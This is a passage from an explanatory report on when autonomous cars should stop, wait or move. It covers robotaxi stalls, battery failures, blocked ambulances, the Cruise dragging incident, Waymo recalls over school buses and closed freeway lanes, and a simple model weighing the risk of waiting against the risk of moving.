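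The Waymo that stopped on US 101 without a shoulder beside it is one example of the danger. Francesca Favarò and colleagues examined 26 crash reports that companies testing automated cars filed in California between 2014 and 2017, and found that 62% were rear-end collisions. Most happened at low speed around junctions, where cars also stop for good reasons, so the figure does not measure needless stopping. A clearer example came in 2024, when two motorcyclists ran into the backs of Zoox test cars that had braked unexpectedly. Zoox later recalled 258 vehicles to change the software. But those cars braked hard, which surprises a following driver more than a car that has been standing for a minute with its hazard lights on.

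A railway track is the worst place to wait, because a train can't steer and may need more than a kilometre to stop. In January 2026, a passenger train in Miami destroyed a delivery robot that had stopped on the tracks. Its operator, Coco Robotics, blamed a hardware failure, so this wasn't a conflict between objectives. The same month, a passenger in Phoenix got out of a Waymo on light rail tracks as a train approached. An autonomous car should check that the road beyond a level crossing is clear before it reaches the rails. Once on them, it should put getting off ahead of almost any traffic rule.

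### Batteries that ran out in a traffic jam

A stopped electric car keeps using power for its computers, sensors and air conditioning. If they draw 3 kilowatts (an illustrative figure) and the battery has 6 kilowatt-hours left, the battery will run out after two hours, and the car won't be able to move even if the road clears.

On 4 July 2026, Waymos caught in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks apparently drained their batteries and stopped in the road, some of them in junctions full of pedestrians, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Witnesses described cars that hadn't moved for as long as 20 minutes, and drivers who got out to shout at them and found nobody at the wheel. Waymo's staff and the fire department needed several hours to get into the jam and clear the cars.

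The robotaxis worsened gridlock that had already formed. A car with an empty battery has lost the ability to act, so it doesn't count as frozen. Preventing this is up to whoever decides how much charge a car needs before it drives towards a large event, and when it should give up on the trip and look for a kerb. Once the car is in solid traffic, it may be too late to reach one.

Some passengers were stuck for hours, and neither staying in the car nor walking through traffic is always safe. A stopped car can also leave its passenger exposed to people outside. In 2024 a woman in San Francisco posted a video of two men harassing her while they stood in front of her Waymo and the car waited for them to move. A human driver might have backed away. On the night of the fireworks, another passenger had to get out quickly after her Waymo drove over a small firework and caught fire, Trock reports.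 She was unhurt. A second car, with nobody aboard, reportedly caught fire the same way, and stopping would have been safer for both cars.

### In the way of an ambulance

On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about what its head, Jonathan Morrison, called a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. The agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison wrote that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases", and that a car that can't handle them safely endangers the public.

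He also called the problem a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a weakness in a system's specification or abilities that can cause harm even though no part has broken. So the regulator was treating these events as design failures, a category that would also include a stall caused by conflicting demands.

Morrison did not name a company or incident. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions a Waymo in Dallas that partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building in late May. Other videos reportedly showed Waymos blocking an ambulance and driving through an active police scene. The car in the police scene should have stopped sooner, and the one in front of the ambulance should have moved. Programming the cars to be more cautious around flashing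 lights would help keep them out of police scenes but could make them more likely to block ambulances.

NHTSA planned to meet developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. It was also drafting its first major safety guidance for them since 2017 and working on performance standards, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. Waymo had made some relevant changes by December. A software update in June, before the letter, improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in freeway construction zones. An update completed on 6 November dealt with officers who direct traffic by hand, and later that month the company took its cars off all freeways. These changes mostly concern cars that keep moving when they should stop or wait. They would do little for a fire crew blocked by a stationary robotaxi, because the crew depends more on the company answering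 the phone and moving the car.

People disagree about whether such a delay has ever caused a death. On 14 August 2023, an ambulance crew in San Francisco was treating a badly injured pedestrian on a four-lane one-way street. The fire department reported that two Cruise robotaxis had stopped in the two right-hand lanes and that the ambulance couldn't leave until somebody moved a police car from another lane. The patient died at the hospital about 20 to 30 minutes after arriving. According to the department's report, the delay, however small, contributed to the poor outcome.

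Cruise denied that its cars had delayed anyone. Citing its own video, the company said one car left as soon as the light turned green. It said the other stayed to yield to the responders, and that traffic, including another ambulance, passed it on the right. Cruise also said the patient's ambulance left as soon as the crew had loaded the patient.

Both sides agree that at least one robotaxi stood near the ambulance, but they disagree about whether the ambulance could have got past it. That is partly a matter of judgement, since a gap that a car can use may look too tight to an ambulance driver. The presence of the police car complicates the argument further. Even if the fire department is right about the delay, the claim about the patient's death depends on a medical judgement about what difference those seconds or minutes made. The robotaxis may have delayed the ambulance, but the evidence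 doesn't establish that they killed the patient.

### Moving at the wrong moment

Cruise's worst accident happened seven weeks later, on the night of 2 October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, ran into her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

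An engineering review commissioned by Cruise found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Pulling out of traffic is often sensible after a minor side collision, but a car that has run somebody over should stay where it is. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles so that they would stay put in similar cases, and California suspended the company's driverless permits. The car did harm while moving to what would usually have been a better place to stop, so a rule of always pulling over to the kerb rather than stopping in a live lane would also be dangerous.

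In one other case, the operator itself linked a wrong move to an effort to keep out of the way. Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then determined that they might be holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the school bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

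The rules about priority vehicles and school buses both predated the problem, but a change in prediction made the car apply the first where the second should have taken priority. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars in November 2025 so that avoiding obstruction no longer took priority over staying still for a school bus. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy had failed, and most of the violations it was investigating came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

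Priorities were also part of Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It didn't name the other hazards. Stopping in fast traffic might be one, but that is a guess, and nothing in the filing links the defect to an effort to reduce stalling.

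Waymo updated the software, gave construction zones a higher priority and began to return to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents with closed lanes from 1 October to 6 November. On 6 November Waymo released an update meant to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three of its cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

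California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". In the other incident behind the ban, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Highway 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in its other markets, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists as Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

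On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. For the closed lanes, its only finished remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. That prevents further incursions, but it could bring back the problem of the car on US 101, which entered a freeway by mistake and then had no permitted way forward. Hogan raises a similar possibility, that police could divert a robotaxi onto a highway.

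The second recall concerned people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that it came after a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. If the officer had signalled the car to wait, it needed to keep following that instruction after losing sight of the officer. A controller that responds only to what its cameras currently detect would let the car go once the officer was out of view. But a car that retains every instruction indefinitely could stay stopped long after the officer has left, so it also needs a way to establish that the instruction has ended.

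NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a Waymo recall over flooded roads. On faster roads, the cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a lane that could be too deeply flooded to drive through. Slowing down is a sensible compromise in fog, but it only delays a car's entry into deep water.

### What crash comparisons leave out

Crash statistics miss most stalls, and they also miss some wrong moves. None of the eleven closed-lane incidents in the November recall led to a collision or an injury, so crash statistics would not include them.

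This limits what can be learned from Waymo's good crash record. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, examined 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had on comparable roads, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The estimate for serious injuries is based on few crashes, so its margin of error is wide. Waymo has since put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Rivers.

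The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, so if a driver runs into the back of a stationary Waymo, the crash counts toward Waymo's total. It therefore covers part of the danger of standing still, but leaves out patients who wait longer for treatment and passengers stranded on a ring road.

A rough calculation shows how much uncounted harm would cancel the benefit. Suppose human drivers have one serious-injury crash every 4 million miles (an illustrative rate) and robotaxis have 85% fewer. The robotaxis then prevent one such crash every 4.7 million miles. They would make about 23,000 assisted stops over that distance at the recent Californian rate of 4.9 per 1,000 miles. Obstruction would cancel the benefit only if at least one stop in 23,000 led to a serious injury that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

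That seems unlikely for ordinary stops, many of which may last only seconds, but less clearly so during a city-wide emergency like the December 2025 blackout, when long stops and urgent calls happen together. California doesn't require stoppage reports to include how a delay affected people, so somebody would have to match the stoppage records with ambulance and hospital records to find out.

### How long a wait is worth

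Even if a fleet is safer than human drivers overall, each car still has to decide when to stop waiting. Suppose that moving now carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of serious harm, and that standing in the lane adds a risk of 1 in a million per second. These numbers, like the others below, are illustrative. Ten seconds of waiting then adds as much risk as moving. If the car learns nothing in those ten seconds and nothing around it changes, it takes the original risk anyway when it moves, so waiting has doubled the total risk.

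Waiting helps only if it makes the move safer. Let r(t) be the risk of moving after t seconds and s the risk that each second of standing adds. The total is

r(t) + st,

and waiting pays only while r falls faster than s per second. For example, suppose a van hides part of the road, and the risk of moving falls as the car gets a better view, quickly at first and then more slowly:

r(t) = (2 + 8e^(−t/3)) in a million.

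In the live lane, the car should wait about 2.9 seconds. By then the risk of moving has halved to 5 in a million, and the total risk, including the wait, is 7.9 in a million. After about 7.3 seconds, the total is back to 10 in a million, the same as if the car had moved immediately.

The best wait depends heavily on where the car is standing:

| Where the car waits | Risk added per second | Best wait |
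|---|---|---|
| At the kerb | 1 in 100 million | About 17 seconds |
| In a city traffic lane | 1 in a million | About 3 seconds |
| In a freeway lane | 1 in 100,000 | None |

A single time limit for every stop would therefore be too long in some places and too short in others. The time the car has already waited should also matter only as evidence of whether more waiting will help.

Some of these risks change over time. On a level crossing, the added risk may be almost nothing until a train arrives. An ambulance coming up behind the car can also raise the risk suddenly. In a 1993 model of cardiac arrest, Mary Larsen and colleagues estimated that the chance of survival falls by 5.5 percentage points for each minute without any treatment. If the car alone is holding up treatment for such a patient, each second of delay lowers the chance of survival by about 0.09 percentage points, about 900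 times the risk assumed for the city lane. The car should move out of the way at once if it has anywhere safe to go, even if that means mounting a kerb or crossing a red light under an officer's direction.

After a collision with a pedestrian, moving becomes more dangerous than standing still. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that somebody is under the car and that moving would seriously injure them. At the city lane's rate, the car could stand there for nearly three hours before the risk of waiting matched the risk of moving, and somebody could look underneath long before then.
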